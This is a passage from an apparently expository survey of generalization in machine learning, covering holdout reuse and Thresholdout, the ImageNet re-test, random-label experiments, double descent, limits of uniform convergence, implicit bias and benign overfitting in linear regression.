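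The chosen model usually does not minimize the empirical risk, which was still falling at that point. It also usually does not minimize the population risk over the whole class, because the search covers only the models along one path. Yao and colleagues' analysis suggests why early stopping with a held-out set still works. Early in the run, the sample path is close to the population path, so steps that lower the training loss also lower the population risk. The held-out set is needed to detect when this stops being true.

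Designers also use held-out sets to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the step length or the number of layers. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, argues that tuning hyperparameters on validation data differs little, statistically, from training on that data by gradient descent. In both cases the model comes to depend on the sample used to score it.

### How reuse wears out a held-out set

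People rarely use a held-out set only once. The union bound accounts for this reuse if they fix the list of models in advance, but not if the reuse is *adaptive*, meaning that earlier scores influence which model they test next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the error can become. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on fresh data. An analyst computes the correlation of each attribute with the label on both sets, and keeps the attributes whose correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation (0.01) from zero. The final classifier adds up 500 of these attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

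The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, but 50% on fresh data. By chance, about 500 attributes pass the filter, with an average correlation of about 0.015 on the held-out set. Each one alone predicts the held-out labels correctly about 50.6% of the time, and adding up 500 of them raises this to about 63%. The analyst used the held-out set only to check each attribute, and never trained on it in the usual sense. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which averages over several ways of splitting the data, would not have prevented the problem.

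Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst asks for the average of some quantity, the program computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the held-out value is close to it. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The noise limits the influence of any single held-out example on the answers, which is a form of the stability that also explains why penalized ERM works. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 0.04 of the truth, although with less noise than the proof requires.

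*The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions an analyst can answer reliably with a held-out set of $n$ examples. The number is exponential in $n$ if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but only proportional to $n$ if the analyst chooses them adaptively and sees exact answers. Thresholdout raises the adaptive limit to about $n^2$. Questions on which the training and held-out values agree hardly count towards this limit, so their number can be exponential in $n$.

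These limits are for the worst case. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, report that with two classes, someone who learns the accuracy of $k$ adaptively chosen classifiers on $n$ test examples can build one whose score is too high by about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 classifiers and 10,000 test examples, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants. They prove that the possible overestimate is smaller with many classes. With 1,000 classes, it is about 0.01 in the same example, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

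### The ImageNet re-test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to select the ones that showed a given object, using nearly the same instructions as the original. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

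Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows a strong and a weak model for each dataset.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
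| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error cannot explain drops this large, since on 10,000 images it is at most about one point at 95% confidence. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, with each additional point on the old test set corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If adaptation to the old test images had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, because they are the product of more tuning.

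Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, which makes the drop mainly a shift gap. To test this, they drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often workers had selected each image as an example of its class. The original test images had an average selection rate of 71%.

| Average selection rate of new images | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
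|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The selection rates do not fully explain the drop, because accuracy falls most on the set that best matches the original rate.

Despite years of reuse, the old test sets had therefore remained a good guide to which model was better. The ImageNet model with the highest old score came within a tenth of a point of the highest new accuracy. But the old scores overestimated accuracy on new photographs by about 11 points, even though Recht and colleagues had tried to reproduce the same distribution. The experiment does not rule out overfitting that lowers accuracy on new photographs by about the same amount for every model. Detecting it would require a second test set from exactly the original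 distribution, and the researchers knew of none.

They offer two possible reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may act only on clear improvements, which limits what they learn about the test set. Another possible reason is that the usual methods produce similar models, so researchers test few that are really different. The experiment gave little evidence favoring either explanation.

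### Later evidence on reuse

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because the organizers split the test data at the start. Throughout the competition, a public leaderboard shows competitors' scores on one part, while the other part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) compared the two sets of scores across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concludes from this result and the ImageNet re-test that overfitting through test-set reuse was not the main problem with benchmarks.

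*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a contest with nearly 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results.

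Small test sets are more vulnerable to overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an AI competition. By 2024, its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With this many scores, the highest can be well above a system's true accuracy by chance alone. If 10,000 unrelated systems each had a 50% chance of solving any given task, the best would typically score about 69%. Real entries resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but competitors could increase it by adapting their systems to their scores.

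### When the held-out loss is the wrong measure

A fresh held-out set can still mislead if the loss on it does not measure what the designer wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first stage of training, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The validation loss began to rise after one epoch, the usual signal to stop, but the team trained for 16 epochs because human raters preferred the answers of models trained for longer. A reward model, a separate network trained to predict such preferences, also gave these answers higher scores. The team chose the final checkpoint of this stage using reward model scores on held-out prompts.

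The paper does not explain the disagreement, but an invented example shows one way it can arise. Suppose a model's most probable token is the right one at 80% of positions, both early and late in training. Early on, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 at these positions and 0.1 at the others, for an average loss of 0.75. Later, the model is more confident and the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01. The average loss rises to 0.96, although the most probable token is right just as often. The disagreement can also arise because validation loss compares the model with one human answer, while a rater may like a different answer just as well.

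In this stage of InstructGPT, gradient descent lowered the next-token loss on the training answers, and checkpoint selection raised a reward model's estimate of human preference. That estimate was imperfect. In a test of generalization, such reward models predicted the preferences of the people whose ratings they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other people with 69.6%.

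## Networks that fit random labels, and the end of the classical picture, 2016 to 2019

Structural risk minimization and early stopping both guard against fitting the training sample too closely. By the mid-2010s, many successful image classifiers had more parameters than training examples. Developers often trained these networks until they made no errors on the training sample, yet the networks made few errors on new images. An experiment published in 2016 ruled out one possible explanation, that the networks could represent only fairly simple functions despite their size.

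### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the networks again with the same settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so nothing learned from them can raise test accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. The table gives the results without explicit regularization (measures added to prevent overfitting).

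| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

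Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted the training sample when random pixels replaced the images. When only some of the labels were random, Inception still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. It had therefore learned from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

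Zhang and colleagues also measured the contribution of explicit regularization, using weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops) and dropout (switching off random units during training). On CIFAR-10, removing weight decay and random crops lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, removing all three regularizers lowered it from 77.8% to 59.8%, but data augmentation alone raised it to 73.0%. Even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still learned 91.2% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. The researchers concluded that explicit regularization can help but is neither necessary for generalization nor sufficient by itself.

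### Why capacity bounds become empty

A bound based on VC dimension depends on the class of models and the number of examples, but not on the labels. It therefore has the same value whether Inception is trained on true labels or random ones. With random labels, Inception's training error was 0 and its test error about 0.90, so a valid bound on the generalization gap must be at least about 0.90. With true labels the gap was 0.14, and no bound of this kind can explain why it was so small.

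These networks can fit any labels on the training set. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. A class of functions that can fit any labels on the sample has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample, so Vapnik's bound exceeds 1.

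Rademacher complexity, a later measure of capacity, measures how well, on average, the best model in a class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The random-label experiment came close to measuring it directly, and the result was near 1. Uniform stability, the kind of stability that explains why penalized ERM works, does not depend on the labels either, so the same objection applies.

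These theorems are all true, but they give only upper limits on the gap, and a limit of 1 allows a small gap as well as a large one.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, population risk falls and then rises as the class of models grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended this curve past the point where the model can fit every training example in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each model computed $N$ random wave-shaped functions of the image, called features, and training adjusted only their coefficients to minimize squared loss.

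With few features, the model cannot fit the sample, and its training and test risks are close. Adding features lowers both at first. As the number of features $N$ approaches the number of examples, the training risk keeps falling but the test risk rises, as in the textbook account.

The test risk peaks at 10,000 features, the *interpolation threshold*, where the model can only just fit all 10,000 examples. Essentially only one set of coefficients fits them, and many of these coefficients have to be very large because features with little relation to the digits must help match the labels exactly. The resulting classifier has no predictive ability on new digits.

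Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample exactly. Belkin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding features allows more exact fits, some with smaller norms, and the test risk falls again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They call the whole curve *double descent*. In a smaller example with ten data points, the fitted function had a norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. Both functions pass through all ten points, but the one with 4,000 features is much smoother.

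Linear regression shows how high the peak can be. Suppose each input consists of $p$ independent standard normal numbers, the labels contain noise of variance 1, and the learner takes the least-squares solution, choosing the one with the smallest norm if there are several. The noise then adds $p/(n-p-1)$ to the expected excess risk when $p < n-1$, and $n/(p-n-1)$ when $p > n+1$. For 100 examples this gives:

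| Number of parameters $p$ | Excess risk due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

The noise adds less error with 1,000 parameters than with 50, although the larger model fits the noise exactly. But the larger model also misses most of the signal. With 100 examples, it recovers on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true coefficient vector, so low total risk requires further conditions on the data.

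The same formulas show that more data can make a model worse, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 98 raises the noise term from 1.0 to 98, because 98 is close to the largest number of examples the model can fit exactly.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern image classifiers and in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. The test error tends to peak when this number is near the size of the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. Stopping at the first rise can therefore miss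 a lower error later. More data can also hurt. On a translation task, models of some sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 samples than when trained on 4,000.

The peak is strongest when some labels are wrong, and it often disappears if training stops at the best moment. Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception on the image benchmark CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Practitioners may therefore rarely see the peak, but double descent is still evidence against a general rule that larger models overfit more.

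### The argument against uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to save uniform convergence by applying it to a smaller class of functions. A network can represent functions that SGD would never reach on real data, and a bound doesn't need to cover those. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even this approach can fail.

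They first tested existing generalization bounds based on the size of the trained weights, using five-layer networks trained one example at a time on MNIST digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of almost five. This mismatch was smaller when training used larger batches.

They then constructed a problem in which the failure is provable. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label $y = \pm 1$, and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates, which are normally distributed around zero and unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, so its final weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier computes a score and predicts the score's sign. In the problem as they scale it, the following amounts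 count in favor of the correct label:

- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and, if $D$ is 1,024 times the number of examples, a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.
- On a training input, the signal again contributes 4. The weights also contain a copy of this input's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36.
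- On a training input with the signs of its noise coordinates reversed, the same copy subtracts 32. The total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the *reversed sample*, which is the training sample with all its noise reversed. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. For a uniform bound to hold with 75% confidence, there must be a set of samples, with total probability at least 3/4, such that the bound covers the gap of every model trained on one sample in the set and scored on any other. A randomly drawn sample and its reversal are both in this set with probability at least 1/2. The set therefore contains at least one sample and its reversal for which the model trained on the sample has a population risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the reversal. The bound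 must then be close to 1, even though the true generalization gap is close to 0 and every model it covers may have a population risk near 0.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point in the new sample, even though it had low error on fresh points. They conjecture that SGD gives large networks a boundary between classes that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training points. These irregularities hardly affect the population risk but make uniform bounds too loose to be useful.

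The argument has limits, some of which Nagarajan and Kolter state. It concerns bounds on the absolute size of the gap, so it might not rule out a bound only on how far population risk exceeds empirical risk, although they know of no easy way to obtain one. Uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters, for which ordinary bounds are informative. But these bounds apply to the altered classifier and do not explain why the original one succeeds.

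*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result is compatible with the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theorem means success on every distribution, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution.

### Good and bad minimizers of the same training loss

When many models in a class fit the sample exactly, they all have zero training loss, so the loss cannot determine which one training produces. The two memorizing rules in the earlier ID-number example, for instance, had population risks of 0.7 and 0.3. Mücke and Steinwart (2025) prove in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* that the difference in population risk between such models can be as large as possible. Their 2019 preprint, *Global Minima of DNNs*, gives the construction for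 both regression and classification.

A *histogram rule* divides the input space into equal cubes and predicts the most common training label in each cube, or the average label in regression. If the cubes shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that each still contains many examples, the rule's population risk approaches the lowest that any predictor can attain. The rule usually does not fit the sample exactly, because examples in the same cube can have different labels.

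To make the histogram fit the training data, Mücke and Steinwart put a much smaller cube around each training input and change the prediction inside it to match that input's label. This minimizes the training loss but hardly changes the population risk, because the small cubes cover so little of the space, as long as the inputs do not concentrate at single points. The result is the good minimizer. To get the bad one, they reverse the histogram's prediction everywhere and then make the same corrections around the training inputs. The training loss is again minimal, but the predictions are wrong almost everywhere the histogram was right.

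Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the best predictor is right 90% of the time. As the sample grows, the error rate of the good minimizer approaches 10%, while that of the bad one, which also minimizes empirical risk over the same class, approaches 90%, the worst possible. For regression with a smooth target function, some good minimizers learn at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, while others learn arbitrarily slowly. The same results hold for networks with two hidden layers if the layers have at least $4dn$ and $2n$ units.

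The theorem implies that for classes this large, minimizing empirical risk does not by itself explain low population risk. Any explanation has to involve something besides the value of the training loss, such as the algorithm, its starting point or the way the network represents functions. The theorem does not imply that SGD would find the bad minimizers, which Mücke and Steinwart construct with a separate algorithm that they describe as useless in practice.

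### Implicit bias and the minimum-norm solution

The tendency of a training algorithm to reach some minimizers and not others is its *implicit bias*. In linear regression, Zhang and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Each SGD step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t e_t x_{i_t},$$

where $x_{i_t}$ is the input used at step $t$ and $e_t$ is proportional to the prediction error on it. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Let $X$ be the matrix with these inputs as its rows. If the rows are linearly independent, only one weighted sum of them fits all the labels exactly:

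$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Any other exact fit has the form $\hat w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, which means that $v$ is perpendicular to every training input and hence to $\hat w$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|\hat w + v\|^2 = \|\hat w\|^2 + \|v\|^2,$$

so $\hat w$ has the smallest norm of all exact fits. The loss includes no penalty on the norm. The preference for a small norm comes from the starting point and the form of the steps, and a run that starts elsewhere can end at a different exact fit.

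Whether a small norm is desirable depends on how the data represent the problem. In the earlier example, the inputs contain a person's height in both metres and inches. Suppose the label is proportional to height, and let $a$ and $b$ be the weights on metres and inches. Every exact fit has the same value of $a + 39.37b$, and so the same population risk. Gradient descent from zero can move only in the direction $(1, 39.37)$, so it ends with $b = 39.37a$, and the inches supply 99.9% of each prediction. If the inches field is zero after deployment, the predictions are almost zero too. If the designer had recorded that field in thousands of inches, the metres would have supplied 99.8% of each prediction, and the model would have kept working. The choice of units therefore affects the deployment risk without changing the final model's training loss or population risk.

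Zhang and colleagues argue that having minimum norm explains only a very small part of why a solution generalizes. On MNIST, a minimum-norm solution that fitted the training labels exactly had a test error of 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

For deep networks, the implicit bias is harder to derive, and it may not come mainly from SGD. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full sample did nearly as well as SGD. In other experiments, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss, and that network generalized competitively. Wilson argues that among the parameter settings of a large network that fit the training data, far more generalize well than poorly, so almost any search is likely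 to find a good one.

### How much of the classical theory failed?

Wilson argues that none of this required rethinking generalization. Double descent goes back at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues, and simple models reproduce the other effects. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of $x$. It stays close to a simple curve on orderly data but can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias* because the penalty favors simple functions without excluding complicated ones.

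The theory Wilson relies on is a refinement of the union bound. Instead of treating all models in a class alike, it gives each a prior weight, fixed before anyone sees the sample, and models with more weight get tighter bounds. If the weight depends on how briefly one can describe the model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that can be stored in $C$ bits has an error rate of at most

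$$R_P(f) \le \hat R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For example, if a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its population risk is at most 24% with 95% confidence. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes usually cannot compress this far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits. At that size the bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing. Compressed size can therefore distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels, which VC dimension cannot do. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a real model with millions of parameters to 16.6%, also with 95% confidence.

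This answers Zhang and colleagues' complaint that nobody had a precise measure under which such large networks are simple. It does not refute Nagarajan and Kolter, who show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a closely related family, are nearly vacuous in their constructed examples. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain the experiments. The bound applies only after training has produced a compressible model, and Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks tend to be more compressible.

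Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objects to a different part of the textbook account. For squared loss, the expected risk of a learning method, averaged over training samples, splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{expected risk} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the difference between the method's average prediction and the best one, and variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Textbooks often add that larger models have less bias and more variance, so the designer must trade one off against the other. Recht, who co-wrote the random-label paper, accepts the bias-variance formula but points out that it implies no trade-off, because it allows both terms to be small, or even zero.

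*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that test error can fall even while variance rises, as long as bias falls by more. Researchers therefore have to measure bias and variance separately.

The theorems of Vapnik and Chervonenkis remain valid, but the experiments contradict a rule of thumb drawn from those theorems, that a model with no training error will usually do badly on new data. Recht recommends almost the opposite, finding as many models as possible that interpolate the training set and choosing the one with the lowest test error. He admits that there is "still a lot of magic" in finding the candidates. Mücke and Steinwart identify the same difficulty for networks trained by SGD. A held-out set can show which candidate is best, but no theory guarantees that any of them is good.

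## When fitting the noise does no harm: benign overfitting, 2018 to 2026

Double descent shows that population risk can fall again once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its sample, but not that the risk ends up near the lowest possible. *Benign overfitting* is a stronger property, in which the model fits every noisy label exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero as the sample grows. The better of the two memorizing rules in the ID-number example came close to this, but only because its designer had built in the right default answer. Researchers still had to explain how an ordinary training algorithm could produce such a model.

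In 2018, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra described an interpolating rule whose excess risk approaches zero as the input dimension grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) determined, up to constant factors, how much noise adds to the risk of the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero weights.

### The theorem and its two effective ranks

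Suppose the inputs have mean zero and the label is $y = x^\top w^*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb E[xx^\top]$ are the variances of the inputs along the directions of its eigenvectors. There are more directions than examples, so the minimum-norm solution $\hat w$ fits the sample exactly.

The theorem uses two ways of counting the directions that remain after the first $k$:

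$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both $r_k$ and $R_k$ are *effective ranks*. If the $m$ remaining directions have equal variance, both equal $m$. If a few of them have most of the variance, both are much smaller than $m$. $R_k$ is always at least $r_k$ and at most $r_k^2$.

The split point $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. It separates the few directions with large variance from a long tail of directions with small and fairly similar variances. If $k^*$ is at least a certain fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$, and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise, for normally distributed noise and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

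$$R_P(\hat w) - R_P(w^*) \le c\,\|w^*\|^2\lambda_1 \max\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\, \tfrac{r_0}{n},\, \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big\} + c\,\ln(1/\delta)\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

The part with $\|w^*\|^2$ is the error in recovering the signal. It is small if $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction, is small compared with $n$. The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ noisy examples. The term $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from fitting the rest of the noise with the tail directions, and it falls as the effective number of those directions grows. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the expected excess risk is at least $\sigma^2/c$ times $k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}$, so no better analysis could remove either term.

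### Where the noise goes

Take 100 examples, one direction of variance 1, and 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Before the split, $r_0$ is only 2. After the first direction, both effective ranks are 10,000, so $k^* = 1$ and the noise costs about

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{100}{10{,}000}\Big) = 0.02\,\sigma^2,$$

up to constants. With only 200 small directions, the sum is much larger.

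| | 10,000 small directions | 200 small directions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ranks $r_1$ and $R_1$ | 10,000 | 200 |
| $k^*/n$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $n/R_{k^*}$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the noise | about $0.02\sigma^2$ | about $0.5\sigma^2$ |

The constants matter more in the second case. The exact formula for equal variances, $n/(p-n-1)$, gives about $1.0\sigma^2$ for 200 small directions, twice the table's figure. (If $b$ is greater than 2, no split point exists in that case, and the theorem states only that the cost is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$.)

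The 0.01 for the tail can be derived by hand. The squares of an input's 10,000 small coordinates add up to about 1. The small coordinates of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product that is typically about 0.01 in size and has a random sign. Suppose the large direction leaves an error $e_i$ on training example $i$. The minimum-norm solution removes it by adding roughly $e_i$ times that example's small coordinates to the weights. This changes the prediction on example $i$ by about $e_i$, as needed, but changes the prediction on a fresh input by only about $0.01e_i$. The 100 corrections have random signs, so their variances add up to $100 \times 0.0001\sigma^2 = 0.01\sigma^2$. The solution therefore contains all the noise in the sample, but spreads it over so many low-variance directions that it barely affects a new prediction. This depends on the variance staying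 low. If the variance in each of these directions rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 in deployment, the same noise would contribute about $1.0\sigma^2$.

The signal survives because it lies in the large direction. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) show in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* that the small directions act on the large ones much like a ridge penalty equal to the sum of the small directions' variances. Here that sum is 1, which multiplies the coefficient of the large direction by about $100/(100+1)$, shrinking it by about 1%. If the true coefficient is 1, this shrinkage adds an excess risk of 0.0001. The signal term in the earlier theorem is much looser, at 0.14 even before its constant. When the implicit penalty is too strong and the labels contain little noise, the best explicit ridge penalty can be negative, because a negative penalty cancels some of the shrinkage.

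Overfitting would not be benign in this example if all 10,001 directions had variance 1. The noise would still add only about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the population risk, but the implicit penalty would be 10,000, and the fit would lose about 99% of the signal. Benign overfitting needs a few directions with enough variance to learn from and a great many low-variance directions to absorb the noise.

In all of these cases, the excess risk is small but the generalization gap is not. The solution has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of about $1.02\sigma^2$, so the gap equals the population risk. A bound that guaranteed a small gap would be false here, which is one reason the classical uniform convergence argument does not apply.

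A narrower form of that argument does. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, bound the risk only of models that fit the sample exactly and whose weights have a norm of at most $B$. For normally distributed inputs, and ignoring factors that approach 1 as the sample grows, every such model has a population risk of at most $B^2T/n$, where $T$ is the total variance of the tail. They also show that some interpolating model has a norm of no more than about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{n/T}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

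$$R_P(\hat w) \lesssim \Big(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2.$$

With $\sigma = \|w^*\| = T = 1$ and 100 examples, the right-hand side is 1.21, while the best possible risk is 1. The bound covers every interpolating model whose norm is nearly minimal, which suggests that low norm is what matters and that training need not find the exact minimum-norm model. Nagarajan and Kolter's negative result concerned bounds that must also hold on samples the model does not fit.

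### Which inputs qualify

The variances must have a small sum, or the signal is lost, but they must also shrink slowly, or the tail has too few effective directions. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues find that very few rates of decay meet both conditions. If the variances follow $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, which is barely fast enough for the sum to be finite. Variances that fall as $1/k^{1.1}$ shrink too fast.

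The condition is much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample. Suppose the original variances shrink exponentially, and each of $p$ input coordinates gets a little independent noise of equal variance. Overfitting is then benign if $p$ is much larger than $n$ and the total added variance is much smaller than $n$ but not exponentially small. With too little added noise, many of the original directions would still stand out above it, and $k^*$ would no longer be small compared with $n$. Bartlett and colleagues regard the finite-dimensional case as the generic one, but it requires the data distribution to change as the sample grows.

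The theorem also assumes that the coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but later work relaxed both assumptions. Tsigler and Bartlett's upper bound does not require independence, and *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition that allows heavy tails.

### When the linear model is wrong

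The assumption that the average label is a linear function of the input is much harder to give up. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, studies inputs with a few arbitrary coordinates and a high-dimensional remainder, and derives what the minimum-norm solution converges to. Let $t_i$ be the vector of small coordinates of example $i$. Removing an error $e_i$ on that example adds about $e_i^2/\|t_i\|^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. The minimum-norm solution therefore chooses the coefficients of the large directions that minimize

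$$\sum_i \frac{e_i^2}{\|t_i\|^2},$$

which is a weighted squared loss. If the linear model is correct, the weights do no harm, because the true coefficients minimize the weighted loss as well as the ordinary one. If it is wrong, the two losses can have different minimizers.

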